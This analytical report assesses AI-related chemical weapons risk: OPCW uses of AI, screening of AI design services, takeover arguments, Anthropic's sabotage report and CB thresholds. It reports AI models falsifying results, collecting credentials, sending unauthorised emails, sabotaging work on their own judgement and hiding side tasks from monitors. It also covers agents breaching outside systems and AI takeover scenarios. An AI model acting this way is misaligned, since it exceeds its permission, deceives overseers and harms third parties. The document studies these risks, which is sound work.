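Half of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. One obvious use is processing the declarations that states submit about their chemical facilities and activities. Around 90 states send declarations, in any of six languages, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, and staff have to enter the non-standard ones by hand.

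AI could turn these documents into searchable records and help staff find inconsistencies, such as one country declaring an export that its trading partner does not declare as an import. The group wants experts to check every record and make all final decisions. It points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is already developing similar systems for nuclear safeguards.

AI could also help identify unknown chemicals. Laboratories usually compare a sample's measurements with a library of measurements from known substances, which fails if the substance is not in the library. Software can predict measurements for substances that nobody has yet analysed, which would make the library much larger. The predictions would need independent checks, because a wrong identification could lead to a false accusation or the wrong protective equipment.

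Combining detectors that measure different properties could reduce false alarms. Suppose two detectors each raise a false alarm for 1% of harmless samples and detect 90% of dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to respond cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01% but also cuts the share of dangerous samples detected to 81%. More sophisticated methods can weigh the two signals instead of requiring both, but there is still a trade-off between false alarms and missed releases.

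The group also recommends that the OPCW use design software to identify chemicals of concern before anyone uses them as weapons. The results could help with detection and protection, but some would be sensitive, so the OPCW would need to take the same care with its research that it asks of software companies.

### Four questions for an AI design service or automated laboratory

An assessor can learn a lot about a service by asking who can use it, what it screens and logs, and who reviews unusual orders. Each of these protections also burdens legitimate chemists.

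| Question | What a good answer includes | Cost to legitimate chemists |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Verified identity, with checks on affiliation and purpose for advanced features | Students, small companies and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify |
| What does the provider screen? | Designs and orders, before any physical work starts | Some harmless research will face delays or refusals |
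| What does the provider log? | Who placed an order, who approved it and what the machines did | Records may expose unpublished ideas or trade secrets |
| Who reviews unusual orders? | A qualified person who has the authority to stop the work | Experiments wait for a decision, and reviews raise prices |

#### Who can use it?

How carefully a provider should check its users depends on what the service can do. A tool that predicts whether a molecule will dissolve in water needs less checking than a laboratory that will make the molecule. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of AI in research, recommends verifying users and their purposes before granting access, but also argues that governance should protect beneficial openness. To make access easier for newcomers, a provider could accept a supervisor's confirmation for a student who has no professional record.

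The customer may also be an AI agent acting for someone. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* calls for agents to have accountable identities, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends limits on what agents can buy autonomously. Without such rules, a provider might know which software placed an order but not who was responsible for it. The drawback is that researchers would have to approve some routine purchases they might prefer to delegate.

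#### What does the provider screen?

Screening by keyword or field of research would affect many people with good reasons to study toxic chemicals, including toxicologists, pesticide researchers and doctors developing treatments for poisoning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore recommends that controls reflect the risk of the work and not just its terminology. Judging that risk takes more expertise than checking a list of forbidden words, so small providers may need outside help.

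An AI system that proposes an experiment should not alone decide whether to run it. The 2025 review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* calls this separating capability from permission. The model can suggest any experiment, but independent controls determine which chemicals and actions the laboratory will accept. The review warns against relying on one generative model to approve another's work, presumably because both might make the same mistake.

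Providers can use chemical safety tests to compare models. The same review describes ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 test items on subjects such as the properties and legal uses of chemicals, and notes that it had not been peer reviewed. A good score would show that a model handles such questions well, but not that a laboratory stops dangerous orders, because stopping such an order depends on the whole system, including the staff. Safeguards on general chatbots raise related problems but need their own tests.

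#### What does the provider log?

Logs are the protection most likely to benefit legitimate users too, because a full record of what the machines did helps chemists repeat an experiment or find out why it failed. The same record may reveal a company's plans for a new drug, but providers can reduce this risk by restricting who can read the logs and recording each time someone reads them.

An assessor also needs to find out how long the provider keeps its logs and which authorities can request them, especially when the customer and the laboratory are in different countries. If investigators cannot obtain the logs, the provider may still use them to improve its own screening, but they cannot make up for weaker purchase monitoring.

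#### Who reviews unusual orders?

Reviewing flagged orders can take a lot of staff time even when the screening is accurate. Suppose a laboratory receives 100,000 orders a year and one of them is malicious. If the screening wrongly flags 1% of the harmless orders, staff must review about 1,000 of them. At half an hour each, that takes about 500 hours, or nearly a third of one person's working year. If it wrongly flags 5%, the reviews take about 2,500 hours, and about 5,000 harmless orders wait for a decision instead of 1,000.

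A reviewer who sees 1,000 false alarms for every real one may start approving orders without much thought. An assessor should therefore ask how many orders the provider flagged, how many it refused, how many it later found to be harmless, and how long each review took. A provider that has never refused an order may have only honest customers or a screening system that doesn't work, and controlled tests with harmless stand-in orders could help show which.

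Self-driving laboratories make review harder because the software can choose new experiments overnight. Requiring a person to approve every step would remove much of the benefit. A reviewer could instead approve a range of experiments in advance, and the laboratory would stop if the software tried to go outside it. The review of language models in organic synthesis also recommends an emergency stop that works independently of the AI system. The emergency stop would matter if the software made a serious error or if an intruder took control of it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* identifies such a takeover as a separate risk. Chemists would occasionally have an experiment interrupted, but the provider can make this less disruptive by having someone on call at night.

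## Assessing whether a misaligned system could cause mass deaths

Controls on automated laboratories mostly assume that a person is responsible for each order, even when an AI agent places it. A misaligned system could act without any such person. To cause mass deaths on purpose, it would need a goal that mass deaths would advance, the ability to plan a long project, access to physical means or to people who would act for it, and enough time undetected to finish.

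People who disagree about the overall danger may disagree about only one of these four conditions, so it helps to judge each separately. As with the stages of a weapons programme, an assessor has to estimate the chance of each condition assuming that the system has met the earlier ones. Suppose an assessor gives a future system a 2% chance of having such an aim, a 50% chance of planning well enough, a 10% chance of gaining access and a 20% chance of escaping detection. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 0.02%.

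These figures are invented, but they show how a more capable model can raise the total by increasing more than one of the probabilities. If it raised the chance of adequate planning to 75%, the total would be 0.03%. The same model would probably be better at concealment too, and if the chance of escaping detection also rose to 40%, the total would be 0.06%.

### The case for concern

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky asks whether AI systems could overpower humanity if they tried, deliberately leaving aside the question of motive. He argues that human-level systems would be enough, because they could come to outnumber us, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human.

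His calculation is based on a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes a system that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and that takes far more computing power to train than to run. Whoever trained it could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number equals 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more copies.

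The AI copies would have no bodies, but Karnofsky expects they could operate machines and recruit people through persuasion, threats or sincere promises. He also expects them to behave well until they could act together, much as revolutionaries tend to avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. He thinks there would probably be some warning signs, but people might not have time to act on them.

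If such systems existed and coordinated with one another, they would plausibly meet the conditions on planning, access and detection. Karnofsky acknowledges that the argument includes no evidence about their aims, but he says that anyone who accepts the rest should already be worried, and should ask why such a system would be safe instead of why it would be dangerous. This is a good reason for caution, but an assessor can't derive a probability from it. Patients accept that a surgeon could easily kill them because they know a good deal about what surgeons want. Much of the dispute is about how well anyone knows what an AI system would pursue.

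In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a reason a misaligned system might cause mass deaths. They say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, that a smarter-than-human system would most likely consume the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal and wipe out humanity in the process. The system would not have to hate anyone. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if a system doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

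On this view, a misaligned system could cause mass deaths by pursuing an aim regardless of the deaths, even if they did not serve that aim. Far more aims meet this condition than would be served by mass death. But the system would also need enough power to use resources on a vast scale, which makes the condition on access much harder to meet. Astral Codex Ten's review describes the book's story of how a disaster might unfold as only an example, so a flaw in that story would not refute the argument.

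### The sceptical case

Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle: how hard it is to give an AI system the aims its developers intend, whether a misaligned system would succeed against humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

The period before superhuman AI matters because it could give developers time to study systems similar to the dangerous ones. A reader commenting on *The Problem*, an online post that sets out MIRI's position, argues that if people worked with near-human systems for three years before those systems became obviously superintelligent, the chance of an AI takeover would be much harder to analyse. But the delay would not necessarily make people safer, since companies might spend that time giving AI systems more access.

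Other sceptics question whether superintelligence is coming. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport complains that Yudkowsky spent an interview explaining why such systems would be dangerous without explaining how anyone would build one. This criticism of the interview is fair, but it is weaker against Karnofsky's argument, which requires only systems about as capable as people.

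The best-known sceptical study is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. It examines three ways AI might help cause human extinction: nuclear war, pathogens and malicious changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, presents the sceptical view in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, whose subheading includes the phrase "it wouldn't be that easy". ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports the finding that causing extinction would be possible but extremely difficult, with pandemics a bigger threat than the nuclear or climate routes.

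A low estimate of extinction risk is much less reassuring about mass casualties, so an assessor can't apply it to a chemical attack that kills hundreds. Killing everyone means reaching people in remote places and those who have protected themselves, while California's threshold is just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, about 160 million times the threshold. According to The Sociable, a news site, the RAND study itself includes the caveat that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it decision-making power and enough access to critical systems.

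### Would a system that depends on people have reason not to kill them?

AI systems depend on people to produce their electricity and chips and to repair their data centres. A common argument against concern is that a system that killed these people would soon stop working, so a sensible one would not kill them.

Estimates of how long this dependence will last vary widely. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a milestone at which AI systems could survive, multiply and grow without any humans. She considers it a requirement for AI to cause full human extinction, because the systems would have to run the mines, factories and power stations themselves. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about the date in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra, who works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, thinks AI will more likely than not reach the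 milestone within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI never reaches it.

Cotra and Lee disagree largely about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited mainly by their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks hands, energy use and repairs limit them just as much, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week can't replace a person who can work for decades. Six years earlier, he saw delivery robots working well and expected them to spread quickly, but they are still far from common. He adds that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on the tacit knowledge such work requires because automating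 it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

If Lee is right, a system that wants to survive will depend on people for decades, which gives it a reason not to kill everyone. That dependence gives it very little reason to avoid smaller attacks. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Suppose the number is 50 million, and an attack kills 100,000 people spread evenly across the world. About 625 of the dead would be among those 50 million, far too few to noticeably affect the system's power supply.

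A system that depends on people would be at greater risk from the public response, because they could shut it down. But this would deter only a system that expected people to trace the attack, so the reply relies on a claim about detection. It also assumes that the system values its own future, but a system that cares only about finishing a task this afternoon has no reason to protect its supply of chips for next year.

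A far-sighted system that depends on people has a reason to delay, and it might wait, as Karnofsky expects. It would not need its own chip factories at first, as long as stockpiles lasted until it could build them. It might also act early if it thought people were about to replace it with another system. Delay is valuable if people use the time well, but good behaviour during that time is weak evidence of the system's aims.

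The need for people may also shrink well before it disappears. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people the whole production chain requires, because once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough. Lee doubts that it will fall that far soon. He says that even where robots do 99% of a job, someone still has to be on site to do the rest, for example at a particular mine in Chile, and there are many such jobs in many places.

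### Whether chemical weapons matter to the argument

Neither version of the case for concern depends on chemical weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument rests on the use of resources, and Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay mentions biological weapons, hacking and military equipment. Chemical weapons are also missing from the three routes in the RAND study. These omissions make sense because the quantity released limits the harm. A system trying to kill everyone would have to produce and release toxic chemicals almost everywhere people live, and a system with that much industrial power would hardly need chemical weapons.

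An assessor should estimate the chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe of any kind separately from the chance that it causes a mass-casualty chemical release. Someone could put the first at 10% and still think that chemical weapons account for almost none of it. If that is right, stronger controls on chemicals would barely reduce the danger from misaligned systems, though they might still be worthwhile for preventing misuse by people.

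Chemical weapons would matter more to a system with a limited aim, one it could advance by killing hundreds or thousands of people and achieve without defeating humanity. Such a system could be much less capable than the ones Karnofsky describes. But his argument about numbers would not apply to it, and neither would Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that almost any aim leads to human deaths once a system is powerful enough. An assessor would therefore need separate evidence that such an aim was likely.

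An AI system controlling industrial equipment could also cause a chemical release like the one at Bhopal through indifference or error, without using a weapon. Assessors should check which plants let AI systems control dangerous equipment and whether a person or an independent safety system can stop those AI systems.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) judges the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

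That judgement leaves out most of what an assessor of chemical risk wants to know. Anthropic excludes cases in which people intentionally causing harm play a central role. It examines eight routes to catastrophe, including a model undermining safety research, corrupting its successors' training data or copying itself to an outside server. None would directly cause mass casualties. Anthropic chose them as intermediate steps that could make a later disaster possible, and it expects most of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to involve steps like these.

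#### Help with chemical weapons

In some tests where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, it was "knowingly supporting—in small ways—efforts toward chemical weapon development". Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, showed a similar weakness.

This is evidence that the model sometimes complied with a harmful user. Because the aim came from the user, the finding concerns misuse, specifically by a person directing an AI agent. It does not show that the model had any interest in chemical weapons, and it does not measure uplift.

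Press coverage made it easy to confuse the risk from misuse with the risk from misaligned systems. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* leads with the misuse finding, then explains that the assessment looked mainly at actions models take without harmful human input. A reader could conclude that Anthropic had found a model pursuing chemical weapons on its own.

The finding still has some bearing on misaligned systems, because a model that follows a person's harmful instructions might also follow the same instructions from a misaligned AI system.

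#### Evidence about the model's own aims

Anthropic looked for "coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model would pursue consistently across many situations and try to hide. Its tests, which included simulated scenarios and monitoring of real use, found none, but they did find that the model was sometimes too eager. It aggressively collected login credentials when used within the company, falsified results when a software tool failed, and occasionally sent unauthorised emails. Anthropic thinks the simple goal of completing assigned tasks explains this pattern well.

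In rare cases, when the model seemed to encounter serious wrongdoing, it reported the matter or sabotaged the work, apparently on moral grounds. It did this without being asked, which shows that a model can act on aims its user did not give it. This was the closest the model came to having an aim of its own. But the aim was to stop harm, and the more obvious danger would be that the model misjudged who was doing wrong.

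Anthropic is less confident about harmful aims that appear only in unusual situations, and it assumes that some rare ones may exist in areas it has not tested. Even if 10,000 representative tests turned up no case, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 3,000 cases in ten million uses. Anthropic used an evaluation meant to study a model that misbehaves too rarely for tests to detect, but it could not get the model to perform the task properly and has no confidence in the result.

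#### Could the model have hidden its aims?

Passing the tests is much weaker evidence if the model could have faked the result. Suppose that 2% of models like this one have a hidden harmful aim, and that models without one always pass. If 20% of the models with a hidden aim also pass, the chance that a model that passed has such an aim falls to 0.4%. If 90% of them pass, the chance is still 1.8%. Anthropic devotes much of its argument to how well models can hide such aims.

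In one test, researchers told the model to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic calls this significantly stronger than earlier models' results, but says a model this good at concealment would still be overwhelmingly likely to be caught if it had a real hidden goal. That is persuasive for plans that need many hidden steps, but the test is much less reassuring about a plan that needs only one. At an 18% success rate per step, five independent steps would all succeed only about 0.02% of the time.

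Anthropic also trained or instructed models to misbehave and then tried to catch them. An automated audit found 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had planted in an older model. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 35% to 93%. In a later exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained those three to hide what they were doing, and the models in all these exercises were weaker than Opus 4.6.

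The rest of the argument relies on continuity with earlier models, which were widely used without showing warning signs of coherent harmful aims. Opus 4.6 is similar to its immediate predecessor. Anthropic accepts that a model might decide it could not risk being caught and so do nothing suspicious for months. It considers this very unlikely because it would expect to see less successful attempts at concealment first. Karnofsky expects AI systems to wait for an opportunity, so the two positions differ over whether early failures would give enough warning. Neither position has been decisively tested, since a long period without failures would be consistent with both safe models and models waiting for an opportunity.

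Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI companies lack incentives to be honest about risk, according to Axios. The company therefore gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds that Anthropic generally represented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in some places. METR (2026) also reviewed a revised version in March, but recommends its first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. An outside review like this can catch weak reasoning, but it does not involve new tests.

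Anthropic warns that a jump in capability or wider autonomous use could invalidate its conclusions. It has since released more capable models, so its February judgement should not be applied to them without new evidence.

### AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Later in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions with much larger consequences. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

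The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported.

These incidents are evidence that agents will sometimes go well beyond their permission to complete a task, but not that they wish to hurt people. Killing people would not help an agent understand a scoring system, and the agents in Anthropic's case were also doing tests that involved breaking into computers. The incidents give some support to the idea of harm as a side effect, because the agents pursued their task in ways that harmed others. But causing deaths is far more serious than breaking into a computer, and an agent that breaks into a computer might still refuse to cause deaths.

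The Hugging Face incident is more informative about coordination and detection. Karnofsky's argument assumes that many AI systems could work together against people's wishes, and hundreds of agents did so in this incident, though for a trivial purpose. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Tracing the cause of a chemical release a week later would be far too late to prevent harm. For an assessor, it matters more how soon people would notice the preparations, which would probably take much longer than a cyberattack and leave physical traces.

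None of these agents obtained physical means or recruited people to do physical work, so the incidents provide almost no evidence about whether a misaligned system could meet the condition on access.

### Findings that would change the estimate

The table lists results that would make each condition more or less likely. One result could affect two conditions, especially if it showed that models had become better at both planning and concealment.

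| Condition | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful aim | Models pursue the same harmful goal across unrelated tasks, with no instruction to do so, and try to hide it | Auditors reliably find hidden aims that other researchers have planted in the most capable models |
| Ability to plan | Agents complete long, harmless projects involving physical work with little human help | Agents keep failing when unfamiliar physical problems arise, even with more time and computing power |
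| Access to means or people | AI systems can order work or hire people without a responsible person's approval | Providers check who is responsible, and people knowingly or unknowingly recruited in harmless trials report the requests |
| Freedom from detection | Models hide side tasks more often, or developers take weeks to trace what their agents did | Monitors catch most hidden actions in realistic trials, and developers trace them within hours |

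Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch to judge how long AI systems will depend on people. Both would look at how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable the robots are. Lee would pay particular attention to the cost of buying and repairing them, while Cotra would also track how much of chip and electricity production still needs human labour. Rapid progress would move Lee towards Cotra's shorter timeline, and stagnation in general-purpose robotics would lengthen Cotra's.

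Companies are already trying to build agents that can plan for longer and use more tools, because customers will pay for them. Planning and access may therefore become easier for a misaligned system, whether or not views about misalignment change. The overall estimate will then depend more on evidence about hidden aims and detection, which a capable misaligned system would have the most reason to distort.

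## Deciding when a model needs stronger protection

A developer usually has to choose protections for a new model before anyone can measure its risk precisely. One approach is to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Between June and October 2026, the company treated at least six new models as having reached CB-1 and none as having reached CB-2. Most of the evidence in its detailed accounts of these decisions comes from biology, so the accounts are a weaker guide to chemical risk than a reader would expect from the labels.

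### How a threshold turns evidence into a decision

A threshold would be easy to apply if tests could show exactly what a model makes possible. In practice, the developer has to act on a probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. If the model has crossed and has no extra protection, the expected harm is 100 units. Protection would prevent 80% of that harm, and it costs 10 units in money and lost usefulness. The expected benefit is

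0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 units,

so protection is worthwhile even though the model has probably not crossed. It remains worthwhile down to a probability of 12.5%, where the benefit equals the cost. With these invented figures, a developer that waited until a crossing was more likely than not would leave too many models unprotected. If protection cost more or worked less well, the cut-off would be higher.

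Anthropic sets out its rules for catastrophic risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy. With each major release, it also publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, staff test several versions of a model during training and combine automated tests with trials and the views of outside specialists. In-house experts write up the findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

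*Section 2*, a set of reading notes on an earlier system card, explains that version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall risk. The thresholds still have practical effects, since a model that Anthropic treats as CB-1 gets automated filters, controls on who can bypass them, and security against theft.

### What CB-1 and CB-2 cover

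The two thresholds differ in the user they assume and in how much the model has to do.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help? | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team |
| What does the model do? | Significantly helps them make or obtain a known weapon and use it | Replaces scarce specialists in developing and using a new weapon |
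| What is the feared harm? | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Potential for catastrophic harm |

Both thresholds combine chemical and biological weapons, so a model can reach either through its biological weapons capabilities alone. A CB-1 classification therefore does not show whether a model could help anyone with a toxic chemical.

CB-1 concerns people with basic training and CB-2 concerns new weapons, so neither clearly covers a skilled team that uses a model to produce a known chemical weapon faster. This gap matters less for a model that already has CB-1 protections, because its filters also apply to skilled users.

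CB-2 requires a model to replace specialists, not just speed up their work. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably accelerate expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success, but still places it below CB-2. This distinction matters little for estimating expected harm, because a team that succeeds more often adds to that harm whether or not it still needs its specialist.

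An earlier version of CB-2 focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist, as the current version requires, seems much harder than assisting a moderately resourced team. Mythos 5 might have crossed the earlier threshold, depending on how much assistance that threshold required.

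### Why Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards, which it calls ASL-3 protections, because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025).

Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026 for the model behind Mythos 5, which is for vetted partners, and Fable 5, which is open to the public and has extra safeguards. The company found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had reached CB-1. But the model gave specific information that could save even experts substantial time, and Anthropic said it would treat a model this strong as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

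The CB-2 threshold was harder to judge. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought the model was close to the threshold, might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, and could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

The strongest sign that the model might have crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, three of whom specialised in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in language models and had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one on scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that the model made up for their lack of specialist knowledge.

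This is suggestive but far from conclusive. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have had a one in five chance of taking the top two places. Every team also used the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift directly. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested this estimate.

Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and showed poor strategic judgement. For instance, it carried out plans despite having already identified flaws in them, and it missed how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic also expects models to do worse in real research than in tests, and says that getting the best scientific work from one takes expertise in both science and language models. The need for expertise is reassuring about beginners but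 much less so about CB-2, because well-resourced teams are the users most likely to have both kinds.

Anthropic judged the risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. It acknowledged that a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model's biological abilities, though it did not think states were prioritizing such attempts. Even so, its protections may be least reliable against the attackers who could do the most with the model.

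### How much of the evidence concerns chemistry

The system cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 describe the tests in enough detail to separate the two sciences.

| Model, 2026 | Weapons-related tests in chemistry | Weapons-related tests in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | Expert red-teaming and a trial with ten chemists | Expert red-teaming, a trial with five teams, the plant exercise and five automated evaluations |
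| Opus 5, July | None | Five automated evaluations |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Red-teaming, with ratings from three experts | Expert red-teaming, a second plant exercise and five automated evaluations |

None of the automated evaluations covers chemical weapons, so the evidence about chemistry depends entirely on small numbers of people.

#### The June results

The chemistry results for Mythos 5 were, if anything, more worrying than those for biology. Anthropic reports that chemistry experts rated the model's help at or near specialist level, higher than the typical rating in biology, and in a few cases close to world-leading expertise. The experts also found calculation errors, inconsistent estimates and overly optimistic plans. The model presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, so users had to recalculate the figures to tell them apart.

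In the chemistry trial, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports moderate uplift overall and a significant advantage over the internet-only group, but gives no scores. With groups this small, almost every chemist with the model would have to outscore every chemist without it for the difference to be statistically significant.

All ten participants had doctorates in chemistry, although Anthropic calls them non-experts, presumably because they did not specialise in weapons. The trial is therefore poor evidence about CB-1, which concerns people who may have only an undergraduate degree. It is better evidence about the trained team, but the participants worked alone.

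#### The September results

Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A 0 meant the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. Two experts gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

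The median is 3 and the mean is 2. If a fourth expert had agreed with the third, the median would have fallen to 1.5. Anthropic does not explain the disagreement. The experts may have worked on different problems, or two of them may have been better at getting useful answers from the model. If skill explains the gap, the two high scores are more relevant to the risk, because a capable attacker would probably learn to use the model well.

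Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, again lower than the typical chemistry rating. But in its final argument that the model falls short of CB-2, Anthropic refers only to the research needed for new biological weapons, even though the threshold also covers chemical ones. Mythos 5.1 also led on a general test of organic chemistry, a result Anthropic does not discuss in its determination.

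Anthropic says it concentrates on the chemical and biological risks with the largest consequences. This is a sensible use of limited testing time, but a developer that tests mostly biology should keep its more confident conclusions to biology.

### Ruling out CB-2 by comparison

Anthropic did no human testing of Claude Opus 5 for chemical or biological risk before releasing it in July 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the company considered such tests unnecessary because the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. Since Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, neither had Opus 5. In May, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 had also concluded that that model did not advance the frontier.

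Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests overall and beat it on some. Anthropic thought Opus 5 was weaker mainly because it did worse on longer, more open-ended work. In one experiment, the models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, because it spent too much time checking its own work.

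Three runs are weak evidence for a general ranking, though the gap was large. The argument is even weaker for chemical weapons, because it assumes that a model that is worse at designing proteins is also less useful for chemistry, which nobody tested.

In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports the same classification for three later models. It found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5.5 because that model was less capable on most tests. Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological ability on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October.

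Comparing a new model with others saves a lot of work, and it is sound if the new model is weaker at everything that matters. But that isn't always the case. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a biology test, although it was weaker overall. Anthropic's rankings for work on new weapons are also slightly inconsistent. Anthropic ranks Haiku 5.5 "below" Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, even though it ranks Sonnet 5.5 no higher than Opus 5. The rankings are probably too rough to support fine distinctions.

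### Does "not shown to cross" become "shown not to cross"?

If Anthropic cannot tell whether a model has reached the CB-1 threshold, it treats the model as if it has, but if the same doubt arises about CB-2, it treats the model as not having reached that threshold.

The website gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias decisions towards finding that a model has "not crossed" a threshold. This is a fair concern when a developer has not run the tests that could reveal a crossing. It applies fully to Opus 5 and chemistry, because no dedicated test was run, and the lack of one is not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

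It applies less to Mythos 5.1 and biology. Besides the two weaknesses it had found in Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the new model sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published studies. It also gave estimates without stating their uncertainty, and made plans that ignored limits on space and staff. These are positive reasons to think the model could not replace a leading specialist. In the second plant exercise, the specialist teams also scored slightly higher than the generalists, although the graders could not reliably tell their work apart.

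Some of the evidence may still understate what Mythos 5.1 can do. The red-teamers used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects this version had more pronounced weaknesses than the final one. The company says this modestly reduces its confidence. The card is also inconsistent about which versions Anthropic tested. One passage says every evaluation in the section used the final version, while another describes testing the earlier one.

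Time limits could have a similar effect. Models normally had two hours in an automated test of designing RNA sequences. When Anthropic allowed up to 24 hours and supplied graded examples of earlier attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The examples may explain some of the gain, but a well-resourced team would not be limited to two hours.

The criteria for individual tests can also change. In Anthropic's July card, one biology test reached "high concern" if a model fully succeeded with at least one of ten pathogens. By September, Anthropic required full success with all ten. Anthropic doesn't explain why, although it has lost confidence in the test and plans to stop using it.

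Independent review could help with these problems. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's. On chemical and biological risk, outside organisations contributed to particular exercises, but Anthropic reports no outside review of the determination as a whole. A reviewer with access to the chemistry experts' notes might be able to explain why one of the three disagreed so sharply with the others.

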